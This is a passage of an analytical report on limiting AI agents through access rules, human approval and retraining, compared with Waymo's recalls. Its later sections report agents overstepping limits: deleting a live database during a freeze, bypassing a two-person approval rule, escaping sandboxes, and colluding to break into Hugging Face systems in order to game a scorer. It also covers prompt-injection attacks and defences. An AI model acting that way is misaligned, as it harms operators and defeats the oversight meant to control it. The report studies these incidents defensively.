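CaMeL's rules apply to each request separately, at the moment the agent makes it, so they can't easily enforce a requirement about the whole task. For example, a security team might require the agent to resolve or escalate every incident before it finishes, but no single request breaks that requirement. And if a late step is forbidden, CaMeL blocks it only after the agent has done all the earlier work.

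Nikolaou and colleagues add a check before the planner's program runs. Their software maps every route the program could take and tests each one against the rules. If a route breaks a rule, the planner receives that route as feedback and tries to repair the program. A company could use this to require a backup before every deletion. The check would confirm that the backup step comes first, but not that the backup is complete. It can also reject safe programs because it simplifies loops.

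### What the protection costs

Limits of this kind make an agent less flexible. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, quotes a paper on several such designs for agents, which "explicitly prevent them from solving arbitrary tasks". CaMeL's planner has to write its whole program before the system reads the data. If a user says "do what Bob asks in his email", the planner can't specify the right steps because they depend on an email the system hasn't read yet. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, found that most of the failures on ordinary tasks came from setting the plan too early.

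Kolluri and colleagues report that CaMeL and similar defences reduce task completion by up to 30% compared with an undefended agent on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks. Some later tests of CaMeL have been less favourable. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reran it on 16 banking tasks, three times each, with two models. When CaMeL's rules were switched on, task completion fell from 66.7% to 37.5% with one model and from 70.8% to 37.5% with the other. The planner and reader were separate in every run, so the drop measures the effect of the rules alone. With so few tasks, the margins of error are more than 20 percentage points either way.

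In *SecureClaw* (2026), an adapted version of CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for the paper's own system. CaMeL is also slow, which *ToolFence* (2026) attributes to writing the program, rewriting it after errors and calling the reader for each piece of untrusted text. Both papers were promoting rival designs, so the researchers had little reason to get the best out of CaMeL.

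Requiring an agent to plan a whole task in advance hurts its performance less as models improve. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested five models and found much smaller losses with Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 than with the older GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Stronger models are better at planning ahead, so retraining can reduce the performance lost to such a constraint.

Better design helps too. Randori, the agent built for *The LLMbda Calculus*, completed 75% of the banking tasks with its rules switched on. It first runs each program with simulated tools, and its planner can approve certain uses of untrusted data before seeing anything an attacker might have written. When the researchers removed the planner's ability to approve these uses, completion with one model fell from 75% to 62.5%.

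Peters-Gill and colleagues also measured how well CaMeL protects systems in which one agent delegates work to others. They put it around every agent and ran 949 attack cases for each model.

| Model | Attacks that succeeded with no defence | Attacks that succeeded with CaMeL around each agent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% |
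| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

CaMeL made the older models about as safe on this test as the newest ones. It did not improve GPT-5.5's result, because GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without it. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against concluding that better models have made the constraint unnecessary. The attacks in the test were fixed, and attackers who could adapt in a large public competition found successful attacks on every leading model included.

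### When the limit is a person

Many agents rely on human approval for consequential actions. In Microsoft's code editor, the coding assistant GitHub Copilot can read files freely but needs the user's approval for most other actions. CaMeL can also request the user's approval when a rule blocks a step.

Human approval of an agent's actions depends, like Haddon's seat belt, on someone doing the right thing every time, so it is less of an external constraint than it looks. The approver is a human operator, so "fix the system, not the person" applies in its original form. A company will probably gain more from giving approvers fewer and clearer decisions than from telling them to concentrate.

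*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three small studies of how well people catch an agent's mistakes. In the first, 12 employees of a technology company supervised an agent that used a web browser. They ran three tasks at once and could edit the agent's plan, take over the browser and approve irreversible steps. The person and agent together got 16 of 31 attempts wrong, excluding those that ran out of time or hit technical faults. The hardest task, working out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes, went wrong in 10 of 12 attempts. One participant accepted the agent's record that it had put three items in a shopping cart, although the browser showed two.

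The researchers then tried other ways of presenting the agent's work and combined the best ideas in a new display, which set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. They tested it on 12 people, who had to decide whether the agent's answers were correct. The results below use Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the results, with a correction for small samples:

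- time taken to find errors fell (*g* = −0.65)
- accuracy barely changed (*g* = 0.18)
- confidence in the agent, when people missed an error, rose (*g* = 0.85)

People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent had approached the task reasonably. A clearer account of the agent's work can therefore make a bad answer more convincing. The samples were small, and in the last two studies people judged finished answers rather than approving a single deletion. But someone approving a deletion usually has less time and less information.

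Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that overseeing agents makes people worse at overseeing them. Users have to approve one request after another while doing their own work, and eventually stop paying close attention, which researchers call approval fatigue. They also get less practice at the task, so they become worse at spotting mistakes. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in industrial automation in 1983. Mitchell and colleagues recommend building in pauses at important decisions, rotating reviewers, and keeping up reviewers' skills. Their paper draws on other people's research and doesn't test these remedies.

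Approval fatigue is hard to detect from approval rates alone. If five of every 1,000 requests are dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.5% of all requests, while one who approves everything without reading it approves 100%. A company could tell the two apart by planting a few requests that a careful reviewer should reject, with the actions disabled, and counting how many the reviewer approves.

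Limits enforced by code can reduce how often an agent asks for approval. Kolluri and colleagues compared four agents on AgentDojo, all running on OpenAI's o3-mini model. The first asked for approval before every consequential action. The others tracked which data was untrusted and asked only when an action broke a rule.

| Agent | Tasks completed with no approvals | Approval requests in all completed tasks |
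|---|---|---|
| Asks before every consequential action | 24.3% | 48.2 |
| Tracks untrusted data and asks only when a rule requires it | 35.5% | 32.4 |
| Also hides untrusted text from the planner | 50.1% | 18.8 |
| Also tells the planner what the rules are | 59.1% | about 17 |

This also changes how we should judge the amount of work lost to such defences. Earlier comparisons counted every task the undefended agent finished, as if it could act without anyone's permission. A company that requires approval for consequential actions would get far less unattended work from that agent, and the constrained agents do better on this measure.

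The researchers counted the requests and assumed that a person would grant them, so they didn't test whether people review 17 requests more carefully than 48. Some of the reduction comes from requests that cover more at once. If an email contains ten jobs, the agent in the last row can ask the user to vouch for the whole email instead of asking ten times. That is less tiring, but it gives the user only one chance to notice that one of the jobs is wrong.

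### How limits wear away

The tests with five models from three companies support the claim that constraints still work when the model changes. The same design kept successful attacks to 0.5% or less with all five, although their weights and training differed. A company that switches models can keep its permissions, but it loses any fix that was trained into the old model.

But constraints depend on the rest of the system staying the same. CaMeL's designers built it for a single agent. When Peters-Gill and colleagues applied it to agents that call other agents, each agent kept its own protection, but the guarantee no longer held for the system as a whole. The remaining risk was small, at 0.2% on average, but losing the guarantee still matters because it is the reason companies accept the loss of so many completed tasks. All the attacks that still succeeded depended on how the agents passed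 work to one another. After the researchers extended the design to track untrusted data between agents, no attack in their test succeeded.

A limit can become inadequate when an agent gets new tools. A ban on the delete command doesn't cover a new tool that merges duplicate customer records and discards one of them. Somebody has to notice that the new tool can do the same harm and write a rule for it.

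Rules can also be wrong from the start. CaMeL's users have to write and update their own, which makes Willison nervous. He has worked on application security for two decades and says he still hasn't fully worked out the permission system of Amazon's cloud service. The code that enforces the rules can have faults too. *The LLMbda Calculus* reports errors in how CaMeL's interpreter tracks untrusted data, and offers another interpreter with a computer-checked proof that it follows its specification. The proof doesn't protect against a user putting the wrong address on the trusted list.

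Permissions probably tend to grow over time, because when an agent has too little access, it fails at a task and someone complains that day, while excess access goes unnoticed until something goes wrong. A company that adjusts permissions only in response to complaints will therefore keep widening them. A manager who sees task completion fall from 67% to 38% under strict rules also has an obvious reason to switch them off.

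The company can resist this by giving each extra permission an expiry date and repeating its tests whenever someone adds a tool or an account. Training fixes also need to be retested, but after updates to the model. A company that rents its model has little control over the supplier's updates, but it usually decides which tools the agent gets.

### Harm within permitted access

One of AgentDojo's banking tasks asks the agent to read a bill in a file and pay it. If a fraudster has replaced the bill, the agent follows the user's request and pays the fraudster with a command it is allowed to use. In 1,296 attack runs against Randori, only two attacks succeeded, both of this kind. The CaMeL paper treats the same case as outside what its system protects against. A rule against making payments based on a file would stop the fraud, but it would also stop the agent from paying genuine bills. An accounts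 clerk faces the same problem and avoids it by noticing that something about the bill looks odd.

An agent can also do harm with no attacker involved. Kolluri and colleagues say that their method can't protect against a model that invents facts or misunderstands its task. In tests on industrial equipment, for example, Peters-Gill and colleagues saw that when an agent couldn't find data for the machine or dates another agent had asked about, it sometimes returned data for something similar. The other agent could carry on without noticing, even though neither agent had exceeded its permissions.

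A company can sometimes replace an agent's judgement about which accounts to delete with a rule. If it records every account's status in one field, a programmer can set the database to block the deletion of any account that isn't marked "closed". The agent then can't delete a paused account, even if it misreads the request, provided the field is correct and the agent can't change it. But if the only sign of a pause is a customer's email saying "please hold off until I'm back in March", the database has nothing to check, and the company depends on the agent to understand the email.

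## What happened when Waymo changed its driver and when it restricted where it drove?

Waymo has faced the same choice as the company with the deletion agent. When its driverless taxis passed stopped school buses, it changed the software that drives them. When one drove into floodwater, it restricted where and when the fleet could go. When several entered closed freeway lanes, it did both, and the cars later entered closed lanes again.

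Much of the evidence comes from recalls. A US manufacturer that finds a safety defect in its vehicles must report it to NHTSA and describe a remedy. Waymo owns its whole fleet, so it applies the remedy itself. The filings give dates, causes and vehicle counts, but they describe changes to the driver only as "software". Waymo may have trained a model further, rewritten a rule by hand, or done both. Either counts as retraining, but we can't learn from the recalls how well further training of a model's weights works.

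### A fault that came with an update

Waymo's cars have a feature that keeps them from getting in the way of priority vehicles such as buses. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), this feature began causing errors around school buses only after Waymo changed how the software predicts what other road users are about to do. Waymo released the new version, dated 20 August 2025, broadly across its fleet in mid-September. After that, a car stopping for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus, and drove on while the bus's red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out.

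This was a regression, like those that later training can cause in language models. It was also a latent condition in James Reason's sense, because the feature caused no known harm around stopped school buses until a change elsewhere in the software exposed the fault.

The first case that Waymo knows of happened on 22 September. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October, prompted by media reports, and Waymo's engineers found the cause that month. On 30 October the company decided to release a fix without waiting for the next scheduled update. It rolled out the fix in stages from 5 November, reaching all 3,067 vehicles by 17 November. With the new software, the vehicles no longer prioritize getting out of the way over staying stopped for a school bus.

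The repair took 56 days from the first known case. Before Waymo could copy the fix to every car, someone had to notice the fault, find its cause, write the change and test it. Waymo also took 12 days to release the fix, which seems sensible because an earlier update had caused the problem.

Waymo linked the fault to 12 traffic citations and no collisions. Before deciding on a recall in December, its safety board looked at how often human drivers illegally pass school buses.

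### The violations that followed

In a memo of 20 November 2025, quoted in School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, Austin's school district demanded that Waymo stop operating when children were travelling, from 5:20 to 9:30 in the morning and from 3:00 to 7:00 in the afternoon, until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. Waymo "disagreed", according to Kris Hafezizadeh, the district's head of transport. Four days after the memo, Topka (2025), the director of NHTSA's defects office, asked Waymo in *School Bus Follow Up Austin* whether it had stopped operating at those times or planned to.

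The halt would have covered more than eight hours of every school day, including both rush hours, so Waymo had a commercial reason to prefer a software fix. But the fix didn't end the violations. The district had counted 19 by the time of its memo, five of them after Waymo told it on 5 November that the updates were in place. Some of the cars involved in those five may still have had the old software, since the release took until 17 November. But FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* also lists violations on 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January, after the release was complete, by which time the total had reached 24.

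Waymo and the district had also tried to solve the problem together. In early December the district provided a parking lot and seven buses from different manufacturers, and Waymo tested two cars there for four hours. Hafezizadeh said two or three more violations followed. A parking lot is a poor substitute for a busy road, where other traffic moves around the bus.

There may also have been more than one fault. The fault in the recall was that a car slows or stops and then moves off too soon, but Hafezizadeh said that some of the cars passed buses without stopping first.

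The January violation had yet another cause. The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal accident investigator, gives a preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). At about 7:55 a.m., an empty Waymo car was the first oncoming vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up children. The car sent a question to Waymo's remote assistance staff: "is this a school bus with active signals?" An employee in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the bus.

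The software had correctly stopped the car, but a person's wrong answer then started it moving again. Better driving around buses would not have corrected that answer, although Waymo could have changed the software to keep the car stopped while its sensors detected a stop arm. The district's halt would have prevented the violation even if no one had identified the cause, because the car would not have been on the road at that hour.

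### What NHTSA's new query shows

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to review whether a recall fix had worked. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified came after Waymo finished installing the fix. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026.

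We can infer little about how well the fix worked from the fact that most incidents came after it. The fault was widespread for about two months before the fix, while NHTSA had nearly a year afterwards to collect incidents. Suppose Waymo's cars illegally passed six buses a month in those two months, and two a month in the eight school months that followed. Sixteen of the 28 incidents, or 57%, would have come after the fix, even though the monthly number had fallen by two-thirds. Nobody outside NHTSA and Waymo can do this calculation with the real numbers. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) notes that the agency has kept the total confidential, and that a query is not a finding that the remedy failed.

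In Austin, by contrast, most of the violations up to mid-January (14 of 24) came before Waymo's letter of 5 November. If NHTSA counted those, many of the later incidents must have happened elsewhere or after mid-January.

If Waymo's claim about citations is complete, it would mean that further changes succeeded where the first fix fell short. But a citation requires a camera or a police officer to record the violation, and the period since March includes the summer holidays. The most cautious conclusion is that the November fix removed one cause of the violations and left others.

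### Why 98% of drivers did better than Waymo

The district's police have compared Waymo with human drivers. FOX 7 Austin quotes Assistant Chief Travis Pickford as saying that about 98% of drivers cited in the first semester did not receive a second citation. Waymo received 24 citations between the start of the school year and mid-January. This comparison, which makes the software look much worse at learning than people, is unfair in two ways.

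Most drivers would avoid a second citation even if they learned nothing from the first, because any one person rarely passes a bus illegally and gets caught. If 7,000 citations, roughly the number the district has issued, fell at random on 200,000 drivers, about 98% of those cited would receive only one. In reality, careless drivers would receive more than their share, so citations may well deter people. The drop in total violations is better evidence of deterrence, though it is only a before-and-after comparison. According to Hafezizadeh, violations fell from between 10,000 and 12,000 a year to a little over 7,000 after the district put cameras on its buses in 2024.

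The other difficulty is deciding what counts as one driver. The district treated Waymo as a single offender, but Waymo's software drives many cars at once and meets far more school buses than any person does. If 24 citations fell at random on a fleet of 200 cars, about 23 cars would receive at least one, and about 94% of those would not receive a second. Waymo can therefore look like the worst repeat offender in Austin or much like other drivers, depending on whether the whole fleet or each car counts as one driver.

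A fair comparison would divide violations by encounters:

violation rate = illegal passes ÷ stopped school buses met

Waymo's 24 violations are about 0.3% of the district's 7,000. That would be a bad record if its cars accounted for only 0.1% of encounters with stopped buses, and a good one if they accounted for 1%. The bus cameras are there to catch violations, so their data doesn't include the total number of encounters.

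Still, Pickford's comparison has some merit, because Waymo can use a single violation to correct all its cars. So it is reasonable to expect fewer repeat violations from Waymo, and to question the fix if they continue.

### The flood restriction

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and kept going. *Waymo's robotaxis keep driving into floods* (The Next Web) reports that the water swept the car into a creek.

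Waymo restricted all 3,791 vehicles that same day, long before it had a software remedy. It used weather controls and changes to the cars' maps to keep them off higher-speed roads when and where flooding was more likely. Judged by speed alone, this was clearly better than the school-bus fix, which took 56 days.

But the restriction held for only a month. On 20 May, during a storm in Atlanta, another empty car drove into a flooded street and got stuck. The Atlanta newspaper AJC (2026) reports that a 20-minute journey took one of its journalists, Rachael Knudsen, two and a half hours that day. Her taxi pulled into a flooded church parking lot, and an employee had to reverse it out remotely. It then drove into a flooded road at normal speed and eventually got out without help. Finally, it took the lane with more water under a bridge and got stuck.

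Waymo said the storm had flooded Atlanta before the National Weather Service sent a flash flood advisory. Waymo uses other inputs besides official alerts, but its restriction still depended on knowing that a road was likely to flood, so it could fail whenever the forecast did. A database permission doesn't have this weakness, because the database can always identify the account requesting a deletion. Waymo's restriction also covered only higher-speed roads, so it would not have kept Knudsen's taxi out of the church parking lot. Where the restriction didn't apply, passengers still relied on a driver that Waymo had not yet fixed.

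The filing describes the April measure as limits on where and when the cars could operate, with the final remedy still in development, although The Next Web calls it a software patch that didn't work. The Atlanta incident is therefore evidence against a partial restriction, and we can infer little from it about whether Waymo could train its driver to avoid floods.

After Atlanta, Waymo stopped service altogether there and in Austin, Dallas and Houston. San Antonio had been without it since late April.

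By November the cars seemed to behave differently around water. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) reports that they stopped and blocked the streets during heavy rain in San Francisco on 18 November. It is unclear whether new software caused the change. Stopping is safer for the passenger than driving into a creek, but a stopped car can delay an ambulance. Waymo paused service in the city that day, and across the Bay Area on 23 November before the next storms arrived. Waymo explained that operating responsibly "means knowing when to stay off the roads," according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026).

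That pause didn't rely on the driver at all, or on a forecast for any particular street. It also left the Bay Area without Waymo's taxis at the start of Thanksgiving week.

### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo's freeway record is the most useful of the three because the company restricted where it drove, then changed its software, then restricted where it drove again. The table combines NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Kelety's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026), and Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026), which describes the later recall, 26E086.

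| Date in 2026 | What the cars did | What Waymo or the state did |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix, once on the 11th and five times on the 19th | Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how it tracked and responded to closures |
| 18 May | Seven cars drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area | On 19 May Waymo restricted freeway driving again, until it could find and address the causes |
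| 16 to 29 June | | Waymo updated the software on all 3,871 vehicles and began returning to freeways on 25 June |
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight closed-lane incidents | |
| 5 November | Three cars entered a construction zone on US 101 near Burlingame | |
| 6 November | One car tried to pass police who were slowing traffic on Interstate 280 | |
| 9 November | Three more closed-lane incidents | |
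| 11 November | | California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, and Waymo stopped freeway rides in every market |
| 19 November | | Waymo filed recall 26E086, covering 4,488 vehicles, with no finished software remedy |

None of the closed-lane incidents in the later recall caused a collision or an injury.

The first return to freeways seems to have failed because Waymo had addressed too narrow a problem. In April its cars had missed signs at planned closures, and Waymo responded in part by tracking closures better. In May its cars entered a construction zone by driving through a line of cones from the adjacent lane. Waymo found that the software either had not recognised the zone or had prioritised avoiding another hazard over staying out of it, and better tracking of closures can't correct that prioritisation.

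This resembles the other two faults. The car in San Antonio had detected the water, and the cars in Austin had already been stopping for the bus. In each case the software detected something important but gave more weight to something else or reacted too weakly. That suggests a common weakness in how Waymo's driver sets priorities, although the filings don't mention one. If it exists, fixing one pair of priorities at a time would leave other faults to appear later.

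The June software was more thorough. It improved how the cars recognised construction zones, gave the zones more weight relative to other hazards, and made a car slow down if it might already be inside one. Waymo also made remote staff better able to help a car that had entered a zone. But the filing describes a better response to emergency vehicles only where a car detects that it may be in a construction zone. On 6 November the police were slowing traffic on an open freeway, so that improvement may not have applied.

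CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports the California Department of Motor Vehicles' (DMV) view that the November incidents happened despite an earlier restriction and after corrective actions. That is a fair description, and it shows that the June fix was not good enough, but not that it achieved nothing. The number of vehicles covered grew by 16% between the two freeway recalls, and Waymo expanded its service area in California in August. Without knowing how many construction zones the cars passed through correctly, we can't tell whether each car had become safer.

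The incidents also came in clusters, with five on one day in April, seven on one day in May and three on each of two days in November. A line of cones that misleads one car is likely to mislead the next, because both run the same software. A similar repeated mistake led to a recall of 444 Waymo vehicles in February 2024, after two of its cars in Phoenix separately hit the same badly towed vehicle. A fleet can avoid repeating a mistake if the first car's error triggers a warning or a map change before the next car arrives, and a restriction can do this much faster than new software.

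### How Waymo could earn its way back

Taking the cars off freeways prevents them from entering closed freeway lanes, but it also removes the most direct evidence about whether the driver has improved. California will keep its ban until Waymo shows it has corrected the problems. Meanwhile, the company is testing on freeways outside the state with trained staff behind the wheel.

A rough calculation shows how slow that could be. The fleet had eight incidents in the 37 days to 6 November. If incidents occurred independently at that rate, the chance of a clean period would fall to 5% after about

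3 × 37 ÷ 8 ≈ 14 days

Two weeks without an incident across the whole fleet would be reasonable evidence that the incident rate had fallen. If the test cars covered only a hundredth of the fleet's former freeway mileage, gathering the same evidence would take nearly four years. Because incidents cluster, even that estimate is optimistic. Waymo can save time by deliberately sending test cars to construction zones or by simulating the zones, but then the result depends on how well those zones represent the ones its taxis would meet.

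Some faults can't sensibly be handled by restricting where the cars drive. On the day it filed the second freeway recall, Waymo filed another for junctions where police direct traffic by hand. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that this recall followed a collision in which a car had obeyed an officer who was then briefly hidden from view. Police can direct traffic at any junction without warning, so Waymo could not have marked the places on a map. It changed the software instead, and had finished updating the fleet by 6 November, before it filed the recall.

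### Whether a halt makes people safer

When Waymo keeps its cars off the road, it loses fares, and many passengers will travel with a human driver instead. Knudsen finished her journey through the Atlanta storm in an Uber with a human driver. If Waymo's cars crash less than people do, a long halt could lead to more injuries than it prevents.

Waymo claims that its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers and 82% fewer crashes that cause injury (Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). If the second figure is right, mileage that would lead to 100 injury crashes with human drivers would lead to 18 with Waymo's software, so moving all of that mileage from Waymo to human drivers would add 82 injury crashes.

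These are the company's own comparisons, and they depend on choosing human drivers who face similar conditions. Waymo's restrictions can improve its record because a fleet parked during floods avoids some of the most dangerous hours of the year, while some people keep driving through them. Unless the comparison also excludes those hours for human drivers, some of the difference comes from where and when the cars drive rather than how well they drive.

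There is some independent evidence that Waymo's record is improving. The Los Angeles Times article *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports the newspaper's own analysis of federal data, which found that Waymo's crashes per million miles are falling. Accidents involving its cars in Los Angeles still tripled in 2025 because Waymo put more of them on the road. The falling rate also doesn't show how the cars compare with human drivers, since it only compares Waymo with its own past.

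Even if Waymo's cars were much safer than human drivers on average, that would not justify driving through a closed lane. Austin's schools asked Waymo to halt during particular hours, and California's ban covers one kind of road, so Waymo should be compared with human drivers in those conditions. A freeway ban may also lead Waymo's cars to take longer routes on city streets, where the risks are different.

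Crash rates can't be used to make that comparison yet, because the violations in these recalls hardly appear in them. The fault in the 2025 recall caused cars to pass school buses, but none hit anyone while doing so, and the autumn's closed-lane incidents caused no collisions. Waymo's cars could therefore crash far less often than human drivers and still repeatedly drive where children cross the road or where construction crews work. NHTSA and the NTSB are separately investigating a January 2026 case in which a Waymo car hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica.

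## What did AI developers change after their agents caused incidents?

In July 2025 a coding agent from Replit, a US software company, deleted a company founder's live database during a freeze on all changes. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) quotes the agent's report: "I deleted the entire database without permission during an active code and action freeze." The freeze was only an instruction, and the agent still had the access needed to delete the data. The founder learned of the deletion too late to stop it.

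In the same year, Kiro, an Amazon agent assigned to fix a bug, took a cloud service offline in mainland China for about 13 hours. It had inherited an engineer's elevated access, and it bypassed a rule that two people must approve changes to live systems. Narrower access would probably have prevented the harm in both cases, no matter how the developers had trained the models.

OpenAI and Anthropic have published long accounts of incidents that their agents caused in 2026. The accounts are self-reported, and the cases are known because they attracted publicity, so they can't show how often agents cause harm or how developers usually respond. A developer that finds a fault in testing and retrains the model has little reason to announce it.

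Public databases of incidents don't solve this problem. Wang and colleagues drew 695 incidents from two of them and checked how far the two overlapped. In a subset with "agent" in the title, one database had 20 incidents and the other had 16, but only six appeared in both. If each had collected its cases independently, we could estimate the total number of such incidents:

20 × 16 ÷ 6 ≈ 53

The two databases together hold 30 cases, so about 23 would be missing from both. The real number is probably higher, because both databases rely on media reports and so tend to pick up the same cases.

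### Four cases from OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model designed to work alone for very long periods. Staff told it to post the results of one task only to Slack, a workplace chat service, but the task's instructions called for posting them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. To do that, the model had to get out of its isolated environment. Earlier models had given up at that point, but this one spent an hour looking for a way out, found one and posted on GitHub. After this and similar incidents, OpenAI paused access to the model, changed the model and its safeguards, and then let a limited number of staff use it again.

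The second case was far more serious. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws, with some of the usual safeguards switched off. Agents escaped their isolated environments and broke into parts of the live systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, sent investigators to OpenAI's offices. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep separate exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

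The breach led Anthropic to check its own tests, and on 30 July it reported three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The models' instructions said they had no internet access, but an outside organisation's test environment was connected by mistake. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also discusses a test in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions online.

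In September another OpenAI model reached the live internet during training. According to the Press Trust of India, OpenAI stopped that training run and paused other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. It also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, cites the pause and the shelved release as examples of taking more time to meet its safety standards.

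| Case | Causes the developer named | Changes to the agent | Changes around the agent | What is known of the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's long-running model | Persistence, poor recall of instructions during long tasks, and tests designed for shorter ones | Trained it to remember instructions for longer | Added a monitor that can pause a session, and gave users more control | OpenAI saw no serious evasion in the first several weeks after the model's return |
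| Hugging Face breach | Impossible tasks, persistence, messages between agents, and training that rewarded cheating | Withdrew the main model and planned more safety training for others | Strengthened isolation, cut network access, extended monitoring and revised its response to alarms | Another model reached the internet in September, but the monitor flagged it quickly |
| Anthropic's evaluations | Weak operational security, motivated reasoning and recklessness | Repaired flawed training tasks, mostly before the incidents | Added a filter that blocks escape attempts, stronger isolation and rules for outside testers | Security tests and most of the paused training have resumed |
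| OpenAI's September pause and GPT-6.1 Astra | A configuration fault in the first case, unmet safety standards in the second | Held GPT-6.1 Astra back | Moved training to offline environments | By 23 October OpenAI was describing how it was resuming training |

### Whether developers blamed the agent

None of these accounts attributes the incident to the agent alone. OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face breach attributes the agents' conduct to a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages that drew other agents in. No model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their improvised message board.

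The test conditions seem to have contributed to the cheating. If the testers had removed the impossible tasks, most of the agents that began looking for a way to cheat would have had less reason to. Limiting working time might also have helped, since agents were more likely to join the message board the longer they worked. OpenAI had given some of them far more time to reason than its products allow, to measure the most the models could do.

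But the model mattered too. Two models took part, and an internal one that OpenAI had trained for persistence did most of the damage. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a summary of METR's investigation, Greenblatt (2026) estimates that the other model, GPT-5.6 Sol, accounted for about 5% of the activity. That is only weak evidence that the internal model was at fault, because each model's share also depends on how many agents of each kind OpenAI was running.

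OpenAI thinks the agents attacked Hugging Face to find the answers to their tasks, but METR concluded from the agents' written reasoning that most of them wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. The remedy depends on the motive, because hiding the answers better would not stop an agent that is trying to trick the scorer.

OpenAI itself also failed, more than the phrase "rare and unexpected" implies. Its own timeline shows agents leaving one another messages from May onwards. Around 26 May an internal team saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security alarm led staff to the test that later produced the breach, and the staff on call advised that it didn't need to be stopped. On 5 July staff discovered that agents had taken administrative control of an internal service. They made repairs and restarted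 the tests two days later.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the breach as a failure to act on several warnings. OpenAI concedes that some of the warnings could have prompted an earlier response, and that the leaders responsible did not see how significant the agents' messages were. It is revising its rules on who must be told about such behaviour and who may stop a test. In James Reason's terms, the unclear rules were a latent condition, which retraining the model would not have removed.

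Anthropic divides the blame differently, between a failure of operational security and two failures in the models. The first model failure was motivated reasoning. The models' instructions described the environment as simulated, and when the models later found evidence of a real internet connection, they may have interpreted it in a way that let them keep believing this. The second was recklessness, a willingness to do harm to finish a narrow task. Anthropic adds that the test contributed by misinforming the models about their internet access and giving one fictional target the same name as a real website.

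Anthropic also writes that its internal security did not contribute to the July incidents, which happened in somebody else's environment. That is true of its own computers, but by its own account Anthropic had relied largely on that environment being set up correctly, and its monitoring had left out tests run by outside organisations. An outside organisation made the configuration error, and Anthropic had no second safeguard to catch it.

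### How flaws in training become faults in the agent

It is harder to separate an agent from its surroundings when it trained in some of them, because it may keep habits it learned there after the surroundings change. Similarly, a nurse who trains on a ward where everyone works around a faulty pump may keep doing so on a ward where the pumps work. The main model in the Hugging Face breach trained during a period when agents could reach the unintended message board. OpenAI reviewed the training records and found that agents had sometimes been rewarded for cheating, for exploring systems outside their task and for communicating through improvised channels. Exploration outside the task increased during one of the training runs that produced the model.

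Anthropic tested this explanation by deliberately training a model on 80 real training environments that either had let models cheat or could have. In simulated security tests, the model tended to break out of its isolated environment and attack other systems. It behaved worse than it had before this training, and worse than several of Anthropic's public models. The experiment used a far higher concentration of flawed environments than ordinary training would, and another language model simulated all the consequences. It therefore shows that bad training environments can cause such behaviour, but not how much they contributed to the real incidents.

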